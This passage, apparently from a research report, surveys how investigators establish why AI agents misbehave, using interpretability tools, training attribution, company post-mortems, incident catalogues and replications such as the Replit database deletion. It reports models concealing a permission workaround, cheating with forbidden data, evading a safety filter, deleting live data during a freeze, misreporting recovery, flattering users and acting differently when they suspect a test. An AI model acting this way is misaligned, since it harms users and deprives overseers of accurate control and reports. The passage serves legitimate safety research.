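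In their simulated office mailboxes, where the model had to learn about the conflict by reading emails, the low rates came mostly from runs that reached neither harm nor refusal. This is a reason for caution about tests that find nothing. However, the researchers also put a run in this category if the model took a safe alternative or passed the problem to someone else, so some of these runs were examples of good behaviour. They studied only one, older model, but investigators can do the same calculation for any agent whose transcripts they have.

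The way a test presents the choice also affects how often a model does harm. The same model did harm more often when it had to respond through a software tool than when it could answer in ordinary text, and less often when it had to find the facts itself. An investigator who simplifies an incident to make it easier to rerun may therefore change how often the harm occurs before testing any hypothesis.

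Investigators could find out how often their methods work by trying them on cases with known answers, as critics of the psychological autopsy have long wanted. The forensics researchers have experimented with a pair of transcripts in which an agent sends money to an address that differs by one letter from a friend's real one. In the first, the agent has secret instructions to use the wrong address. In the second, the agent pays the friend correctly, but the researchers then change the address throughout the transcript so the agent appears to have used the wrong one all along. The final act looks the same in both, and a good investigation should incriminate only the first agent.

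The researchers call this arrangement hacky, and it is easier than a real case in at least one way. The guilty agent was following written instructions, while a model that had picked up a harmful goal in training might have no such instructions for investigators to find.

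## What do a model's internals and training add?

A harmful goal that a model picked up in training may never appear in the text it writes. The goal would still have to affect the model's activations, so investigators can look for it there, and they can search the training for what produced it.

### How the tools work

A model's activations at one point in a text form a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions correspond to concepts. The simplest tool for finding one is a probe. To build a probe for "this is a test", researchers run the model on prompts that describe a test and on similar prompts that don't, then subtract the averages:

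v = average h (test) − average h (no test)

If the activations h point strongly along v during an incident, the model was probably representing the situation as a test. However, investigators have to decide in advance what to probe for, and the probe may instead be detecting some other difference between the two sets of prompts.

A sparse autoencoder gives a broader view. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding together a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary:

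h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, with most of the a's equal to zero

Investigators can use a sparse autoencoder to examine which concepts were active in a model during an act. It is trained to reconstruct the model's internal activations accurately from a few features. The features don't have to make sense to people, so somebody has to name each one afterwards from the texts in which it is most active. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, warn that a feature's name may describe only something that usually accompanies what the feature responds to.

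An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive. They then tested one on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading internals.

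Asking a question can give the oracle a cue to guess from. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two copies of a model together. The first, the verbalizer, describes an activation in a short text. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the recovered activation close to the original. The researchers measure success like this:

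share recovered = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean)

The share was 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. The descriptions often contain invented details. One description for a text about Korean historical records, for example, included a source that the text never mentioned. General themes are right more often than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring words.

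These tools only read activations. Steering changes them, usually by adding a direction while the model runs, to see whether the behaviour changes too. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Šekrst and Geld recount that when researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas feature helped cause the original answer.

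### Inside Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used these methods on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and described the results in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. In one case, the model lacked permission to edit some files and got round the restriction with code that removed itself after running. According to a plausible comment in the code, the removal would keep later file comparisons clean. But Anthropic reported that features for strategic manipulation were active while the model ran the clean-up, and that the verbalizer's description of the step was "cleanup to avoid detection".

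This makes an innocent mistake much less likely, although the model had also called its plan "sneaky" in the transcript, which should have alerted any reader. The internal evidence concerns intention more than motive, since a model can conceal a shortcut just to finish the task. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic as "fairly confident" that such acts were attempts to complete the user's task by unwanted means, rather than to pursue a hidden goal.

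In another case, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, the model ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared. It submitted the answer without saying where it came from. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once it saw the result. This suggests that the search was an accident and the cheating that followed was deliberate. The tools help most in judging whether the search was an accident, because a careless search and a deliberate one can look identical, but the absence of worrying features is only moderate evidence, since a sparse autoencoder doesn't capture every feature of the model. The cheating was obvious without the tools, because the model had written that its margin of error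 should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

In a third case, the tools gave conflicting evidence. A safety filter blocked a dangerous setting that the model had put in a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then wrote a version that left the user to add the setting. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the evasion of a check, not as evidence that the model thought the evasion was wrong. That may be right, but the model had just agreed with the block, and people also come to believe their own excuses. The internal evidence doesn't settle whether the model knew that its developers would object.

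A feature's name can also make an episode sound worse than it was. When a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, the model emptied them instead, and a feature named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic found this episode by flagging transcripts on which a chosen feature was more active than on 99% of a comparison set. Monitoring 50 unrelated features this way would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts by chance. Anthropic filtered out uninteresting groups and reviewed the most worrying ones by hand, but an investigator should still check how often the "guilt" feature is active when the model does nothing wrong.

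### What steering revealed

Even a correctly labelled feature may discourage the behaviour it accompanies. In one session, Mythos Preview searched for login credentials that nobody had given it while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. When Anthropic amplified the feature, the model searched less, often because it refused outright. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered the risky method. The researchers think the feature represents both the risky idea and its badness, so it can encourage the act when weakly active but prevent it when strongly active.

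Steering the model towards a "peaceful" or "relaxed" emotional state made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia made them rarer. Investigators would therefore be wrong to treat a calm internal state as a sign of innocence.

Investigators can also use steering to study a model's suspicion that it is being tested, which is hard to remove by editing a prompt. Anthropic's researchers used their tools to find signs of this suspicion in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits, where the model mostly didn't mention it in its text, and in about 0.3% of its turns in real coding sessions at the company. When they suppressed directions associated with being tested, misbehaviour increased moderately. Most of the increase was in helping people misuse the model, and the effects on deception and self-preservation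 were limited. Steering with random directions, as a control, had smaller or unclear effects.

So the suspicion probably made the model behave somewhat better in the audits. It is less certain that the researchers suppressed a *belief* about being tested. Šekrst and Geld raise this objection to similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.6, arguing that a state that only represented artificial-looking prompts could produce the same results.

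### Do the tools beat reading the transcript?

A reading of a model's internals, like a proposed motive, should help an observer predict what the model would do in slightly different circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* tests whether such readings do this, using a system called CHIVE. The paper's first author also led the work on activation oracles, and the other three authors helped develop natural-language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want these tools to fail.

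CHIVE has a model answer thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each. When an odd behaviour occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt, an AI investigator edits that prompt, and a separate AI judge reviews the experiments. A complete investigation costs about two dollars.

In one example, a user asked the model Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from 0 up to one less than the first value, then adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" caused most of these errors, since Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses when the investigator renamed the two values "a" and "b".

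To test the tools, the researchers gave a second AI, the predictor, a transcript and a proposed edit, then asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They used edits that had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points or by no more than 15. One version of the predictor saw only the transcript, while each of the others could also use one tool up to five times. None could change the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment.

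The table shows the results for 1,294 predictions about Gemma. The score is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen edit that worked above one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
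| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools made Gemini's much worse. The researchers got the same result with a different target model, with more tool calls, and after another AI spent a night trying to find better ways to use the tools.

The tools' output did affect the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus more often predicted that edits wouldn't matter, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that worked and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The autoencoder's descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 edits that worked.

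The descriptions sometimes helped. For the randomNum error, one contained the phrase "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the names. In another case, they misled the predictor. Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned, because it had copied a default value from an unrelated tool. The descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

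This is a disappointing result for tools that had done well on models with planted secrets. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such test, in which an AI auditor had to find the motivation that researchers had trained into a model. Without seeing the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with a natural-language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one. A planted secret is easier to notice because it is an odd concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In CHIVE's cases the cause is usually visible, but so are many other things, and it is hard to work out which of them mattered.

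The tools might do better on serious incidents. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes, and a plan to fool a grader may leave a clearer internal trace. System cards also tend to make claims about what a model believed, rather than about what an edit would do. But *Would this change your answer?* points out that the claim that a model thought its workaround was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have used the workaround had it thought otherwise. That is a prediction about a different case, and the tools failed to improve such predictions. The paper therefore treats causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and calls for system cards to separate what the tools revealed from what a reader could already see in the transcript.

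A very small test weakens another defence of the tools, which is that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. The CHIVE researchers described four behaviours that natural-language autoencoders had helped to explain and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. The right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

### How to catch a false story

A natural-language autoencoder can succeed at its training task even if its descriptions of activations are false. Šekrst and Geld note that the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify an activation. If everyone in a village knows which house is called "the haunted house", a visitor can use the name to find it whether or not there is a ghost.

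Researchers disagree about how training affects this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text was substantial but stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026) studied different models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and found that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful for prediction. A modified training method limited the increase.

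A verbalizer may also be rewording the text or drawing on its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found in a controlled test that the descriptions often reflected the verbalizer's knowledge rather than the activations of the model being described. Researchers can check for this using models with planted secrets. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions named a word that the model had learned never to say at 14 to 27% of the positions tested. Copying from the text can't easily explain this result, although hints in the text could have helped the verbalizer guess the word.

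Investigators of a real incident can check when a suspicious idea first appears in a model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its internal state referred to deception only as it wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict rather than planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces the influence of features, supported part of this account: the model had already worked out the sum and relied more on its own answer than on the calculator's.

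A stronger check is to change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes. In another test, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction, and applied it to the model. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while steering in a random direction had less effect. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the internal state to the choice, but the state might be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about them.

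Suppose a verbalizer produces the phrase "disabling oversight" when the coding agent deletes its monitor. Investigators should check whether such phrases appear before the delete command, and whether they also appear when the agent deletes an ordinary slow file. They could then suppress the corresponding direction and rerun the case many times. If the agent still deletes the monitor just as often, the phrase probably doesn't explain the deletion, even if it accurately describes something the model represented.

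### Tracing behaviour to training

Some early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian, and sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible clue. They suspected the training data, and found examples where somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

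Investigators can also compare versions of a model from before and after a stage of training. Anthropic cut off transcripts just before Mythos Preview misbehaved, then had them continued by both the final model and an earlier version from before its later training. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness were more common in the final model, while deception and destructive actions were somewhat less common. The later training therefore seems to have encouraged only some of the misbehaviour. However, the final model had written the start of each transcript, and that text may already have contained subtle signs of misbehaviour.

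Researchers can also compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a chosen set of examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions of several models on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the differences in activations over the first few words. Adding these differences to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its training examples. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. But each model had been fine-tuned on a single narrow subject. Mixing in ordinary text mostly removed the traces, so commercial models, which train on varied material, should be much harder to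 read this way.

Investigators can start by searching the training data for distinctive phrases or commands to find the examples responsible for a behaviour. Anthropic traced some of Mythos Preview's misbehaviour this way to data that had reinforced very similar acts. It had less success linking the effects of training to individual features, partly because the same feature could influence behaviour differently at different stages.

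Other methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests these methods by planting a small set of harmful examples among many harmless ones and checking whether a method ranks the planted ones highest. The cause is known in this test, unlike in real incidents, where it may also be spread across many examples that each look harmless.

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect data. If the behaviour disappears, the data probably helped cause it, provided that removing the same amount of other data doesn't have the same effect. Ideally, an investigator would repeat the comparison, since two training runs can differ by chance, or begin with a smaller model, since retraining a large one is expensive.

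### When bad training examples spread

A model's harmful behaviour may look nothing like the training data that caused it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that such a model may praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of responses to eight selected questions, and in 6% of responses to a broader set of 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

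In a control experiment, the researchers trained the model on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the code itself can't be the whole cause. A plausible explanation is that the original examples taught the model to act like someone who would secretly give people dangerous code, and such a person might also give bad advice about other things.

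*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this idea with experiments on activations. The researchers identified a small group of directions, already in the model before fine-tuning, that they associate with a persona. When they blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misbehaviour fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the bad training produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of answers. These results are much stronger evidence that the directions cause misbehaviour than just finding them active would have been.

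Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour doesn't always make it misbehave more broadly. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, but made half of the training data ordinary conversation. Only one of the six became broadly misaligned. How plausible narrow bad training is as an explanation can therefore depend on what else the developers trained the model on.

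If something similar caused the coding agent to delete its monitor, a search of the training data for deleted monitors could find nothing, because the responsible examples might involve cheating on programming tests or bad advice on some other subject. An investigator would have to look for examples that imply a similar attitude, then retrain the agent with those examples removed or presented differently.

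## What kinds of analysis follow an AI failure?

Usually only the developer can search a model's training data or retrain the model without part of it. Everyone else has to rely on the developer's account of a failure, rely on press reports and the catalogues that collect them, or try to reconstruct the incident from outside.

### Company post-mortems

A post-mortem is a written account of a failure, its causes and the fixes, usually by the organisation responsible. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later as a stopgap, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

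OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the behaviour to training. Reinforcement learning combines scores from several sources, called reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

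The rollback is good evidence that something in the update was responsible, but it can't show which part. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the new signal. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part", which is a fair description of a plausible but untested cause.

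OpenAI could be much more definite about why it had missed the problem, since it knew which tests it had run and who had decided what. The results of its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the users' reactions.

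A year later, OpenAI investigated a much less serious problem more thoroughly. Its models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

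The researchers then compared answers that models had written to the same task during training, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with those words higher. This didn't explain why goblins also appeared when nobody had chosen Nerdy. But as mentions rose during training in samples with the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 also found many mentions of goblins, so models were probably learning the habit from other models' answers.

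This is a better explanation than the one for sycophancy, because several separate findings point to the same reward signal. If the models had picked up an internet fashion, mentions of goblins should have been spread more evenly. The fix was less informative, because OpenAI removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data at the same time. The case also shows that a model can have a disposition with no motive behind it. The goblins served no purpose that anyone could identify, so looking for one would have wasted a lot of an investigator's time.

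Tracing a behaviour to instructions is easier, because developers can delete a line and run the same model again, a method called ablation. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, posted offensive material on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update had mistakenly restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes xAI's own account of using ablations to narrow the cause to three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering.

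Anthropic also used ablation after users complained in early 2026 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse, and found that an instruction to write less had lowered the results of one test by 3%. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives two other causes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, so the model continued working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. The three faults affected different users at different times, and Anthropic's staff could not reproduce them at first. Someone with only a few odd transcripts might well have concluded that the model had become careless.

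Companies choose which failures to publish post-mortems on, and readers can seldom check the data. These post-mortems are still the only public explanation of most failures caused by training.

### What catalogues record

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with the Replit coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, but Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. It also told him that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself.

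The closest thing to a motive in the press coverage is "panic", which comes from the agent's answer to a question after the event. That answer is weak evidence. SaaStr repeated the word in its own account but mostly blamed the use of one database for both the agent's development work and the live site. It also complained that the agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

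The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, covers the case in *Incident 1152*, which links to five press reports and summarises them. Software then assigned the entry's labels, which include "lack of capability or robustness" for the type of risk and "unintentional" for intent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects such news automatically. Its entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), includes AI-generated text that wrongly states that the data loss was permanent. The text also states that the agent invented data "to cover up the error", a motive nobody had established. The two entries don't strictly conflict, since the agent could have deleted the data by mistake and covered it up afterwards, but neither was based on the agent's transcript.

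Catalogues like these are useful for finding similar cases. In the Replit entry, for example, the database's editor refers to a report of Google's Gemini command-line agent deleting a user's files in the same month. But the catalogues can't establish what caused an incident, and their counts depend on what journalists find interesting.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more selective, listing 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. It grades each case on two four-level scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done. The levels depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, and a Claude model ranks the incidents within each level. In 25 cases the agent showed some overreach and some deception, and in 5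 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs.

Because of the word "knowingly", each entry in this catalogue depends on a judgement about what an agent knew, and the evidence for those judgements varies. METR had transcripts for the 18 cases from its own evaluations. Another 24 came from public documents, which often contain very little information, and at least two companies supplied the last 2 anonymously.

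Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which probably has more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how its models behave. METR also chose the most interesting of over 100 cheating attempts, so the catalogue doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

METR did draw a conclusion about motive from this and other evidence. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. The cases support the claim about hard tasks well, but the claim about power is less certain because METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

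### Which records would settle the cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident into three domains and matches each to the records that could reveal it. Its approach borrows from accident investigation.

| Domain | What it covers | Records that help |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | Those instructions, logs from the connecting code, technical documentation, a log of changes between versions |
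| Context | How the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, what information reached it | The user's requests, web pages and files the agent read, each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
| Cognitive error | Failing to notice something, to understand it, to choose well or to carry out the choice | The agent's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

Investigators can also use the agent's reasoning and actions to help find causes in the other two domains. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to describe flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

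Their list of errors helps separate mistakes from misalignment. The Replit agent may have overlooked that the database was live. It may have noticed this but not understood that its command would wipe the data. Or it may have understood and gone ahead. Only in the third case could it have destroyed the data knowingly, although in all three it might have known that it was breaking the freeze.

Public information is often not enough to establish why an AI system failed. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose private data. As Ezell and colleagues point out, Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for its user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out which, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its outputs. To check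 whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, the investigator would also need documentation of the defences before and after it.

Investigators can use these records only if someone has kept them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage altogether. The paper recommends that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions. Keeping complete logs reduces privacy, because they include whatever people typed and whatever the agent read in their files.

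### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

Even if the records are missing or private, outsiders can test whether the cause named in a report could produce the harm. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) do this in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* with a system called ROGUE-AI, which treats a report as a causal claim with five parts.

| Part of the claim | The Replit case |
|---|---|
| T, the task | Fix a broken search in a demo application |
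| E, the environment | A software project under a code freeze |
| H, the hazard that the report blames | Tests that use the live database |
| a*, the harmful action | Running the tests |
| h, the harm | Loss of live records |

ROGUE-AI builds two offline copies of the incident, one with the hazard and one without it, and runs agents in both. For a model M, the effect of the hazard is the difference between the two harm rates:

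τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here Pr[h | do(H)] is the probability of harm when the experimenters put the hazard in, and Pr[h | do(¬H)] is the probability when they leave it out. The "do" means that the experimenters change only the hazard. This matters because companies that give agents access to live databases may be careless in other ways too, so comparing them with more cautious companies would mix the effect of the hazard with the effects of other carelessness.

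In the rebuilt Replit project, a file tells the agent that the tests and the live site share a database. The tests begin by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Agents wiped the records in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs, which gives:

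τ ≈ 0.5 − 0 = 0.5

The shared database therefore raised the risk by about 50 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna, a model from OpenAI, never wiped the records in 60 runs, so its estimated τ is 0, and its true rate of harm is probably below about 6%. Wang and colleagues also tried two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, three times each. Both asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither did any harm.

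Before testing any model, ROGUE-AI checks that even a deliberately reckless agent can't cause the harm in the control. The control's harm rate of zero therefore mostly confirms that the control works as designed. Nearly all the information is in the harm rate with the hazard, and subtracting the control's rate adds little.

τ also measures the effect of a circumstance, and a shared database is not a reason for doing anything. It explains why running the tests destroyed data in one project when the same act would have been harmless in another. It doesn't explain why some agents ran the tests during a freeze and GPT-5.6-luna did not.

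### Results from 108 replications

Wang and colleagues began with 253 incident reports. AI agents compared each report with the most detailed source they could find and corrected 76. Two reports contradicted their sources. One of them was a story that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation had attributed the deletion to human error. From the reports that qualified, the system built 108 replications of 96 incidents, at an average cost of $3.28.

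Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications.

A case counts toward that 89% if even one run was harmful. In the main experiment, the five models reproduced 57 of the 108 cases, or 53%, and the difference from the control was statistically significant in only 32. The researchers then retried the other 51. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 of these without any changes, so newer models may no longer make those mistakes. Another 16 were reproduced after adjustments, such as giving the agent more turns or adding a detail of the product that the report had left out. The remaining 12 were never reproduced.

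Repeated adjustments like these are risky because a team that keeps repairing failed replications may eventually produce harm in a setup that no longer resembles the incident. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by allowing only changes that the report supported and making the same changes to the controls. Even so, the 53% figure is a better guide to how often a public report contains enough detail to reproduce an incident with recent models.

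In their catalogue, 62 of the 72 incidents that caused real harm involved no attacker. Of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, 88 involved one, as one would expect of security research. In the 62 cases, the agent typically carried out its task but missed an ordinary danger, such as a file path that led to live data. Publicity also affects these numbers, since someone who loses a database to an agent can complain online, while the victim of a quiet data theft may never find out.

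### Why the agents did it

Wang and colleagues also looked for causes closer to the agent's decision. For each of 208 harmful runs, they returned to the moment before the first harmful step and had the same model choose again five times. Then they changed one thing and repeated the choice. They counted a change as removing a cause if it at least halved the harm but a neutral note of the same length did not. The table gives some of the results, and a run can appear in more than one row.

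| What happened when the model chose again | Runs |
|---|---|
| Removing the request for the harmful step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm | 63 |
| A warning about the hazard at least halved the harm, whether it came early or late | 53 |
| The model kept doing harm, and no change halved it, even a warning just before the step | 42 |
| The model seldom repeated the harmful step at all | 14 |

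The 53 runs in which either warning worked look like mistakes, because the agent behaved much better once it was told of the danger.

The 42 runs in which no warning helped are more worrying, and 37 of them came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But showing a model a warning doesn't prove that it understood the warning or knew the user would object. These 42 runs would be good candidates for the slower tests of motive that other researchers applied to Kimi K2 Thinking.

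The wording of the warning also mattered. In a separate experiment on replications that usually led to harm, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 58% of runs when a note stated the hazard, and in 1 of 40 when the note also stated the consequence. Sonnet seems to have had the relevant fact but failed to work out its consequence, which Ezell and colleagues would call an error of understanding.

Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the models explained 2%. This is a reason to be cautious about blaming a model's character, although the 75% figure partly reflects how varied the replications were. None of the five models did any harm in 51 of them, and all five did in 18.

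### What a rebuild can't show without the original logs

According to The Stack, Lemkin's agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Wang and colleagues tested later models and had to fill the gaps with neutral guesses. In one of these, the data disappears as a side effect of running tests, whereas SaaStr described an agent that saw empty query results and then ran destructive commands. The difference may matter a great deal, because an agent that issues a command to delete data is harder to excuse than one that runs a test without realising what the test does.

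The rebuild shows that a shared database can lead a coding agent to wipe live records. It doesn't show whether this is what happened with Lemkin's agent, whether that agent knew the database was live, or whether it believed its own false statement about recovery. "Panic" is also still an untested explanation.

Guesses about missing details can also change the result. Wang and colleagues had another AI model rebuild 11 incidents from the same written records without seeing the existing versions. Harm occurred at similar rates overall, in 11 of 30 runs of the new versions and 11 of 33 runs of the old. But the old and new versions agreed in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident had repeated, which is about what one would expect by chance.

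An incident report can be accurate even if attempts to replicate the incident fail. Seven of the 12 failed replications involved destructive commands or cloud computing, and the reports on those incidents usually give the command that caused the damage but little of what came before it. The earlier conversation may have led the agent to run that command.

Wang and colleagues had the complete transcripts of their experiments, so they could return to the moment before each harmful step. Replit could try the same with the original deletion only if it kept the full log of Lemkin's session and still had access to the models he used.

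## What have investigations of AI agents' break-ins found about motive?

In 2026, AI agents attacked several real organisations while developers and a government institute were testing the agents' hacking skills. Unlike outsiders looking at the Replit case, the investigators had nearly complete transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought.

Investigators used such transcripts in three inquiries into why the agents had done it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins by Claude models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos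 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an attempt by Claude Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a real software project during tests at the UK AI Security Institute, where Järviniemi, Souly and their colleagues work.

| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Four Claude break-ins | Mythos 5 in the UK tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Transcripts of seven runs | One main transcript, then 100 simulated scenarios |
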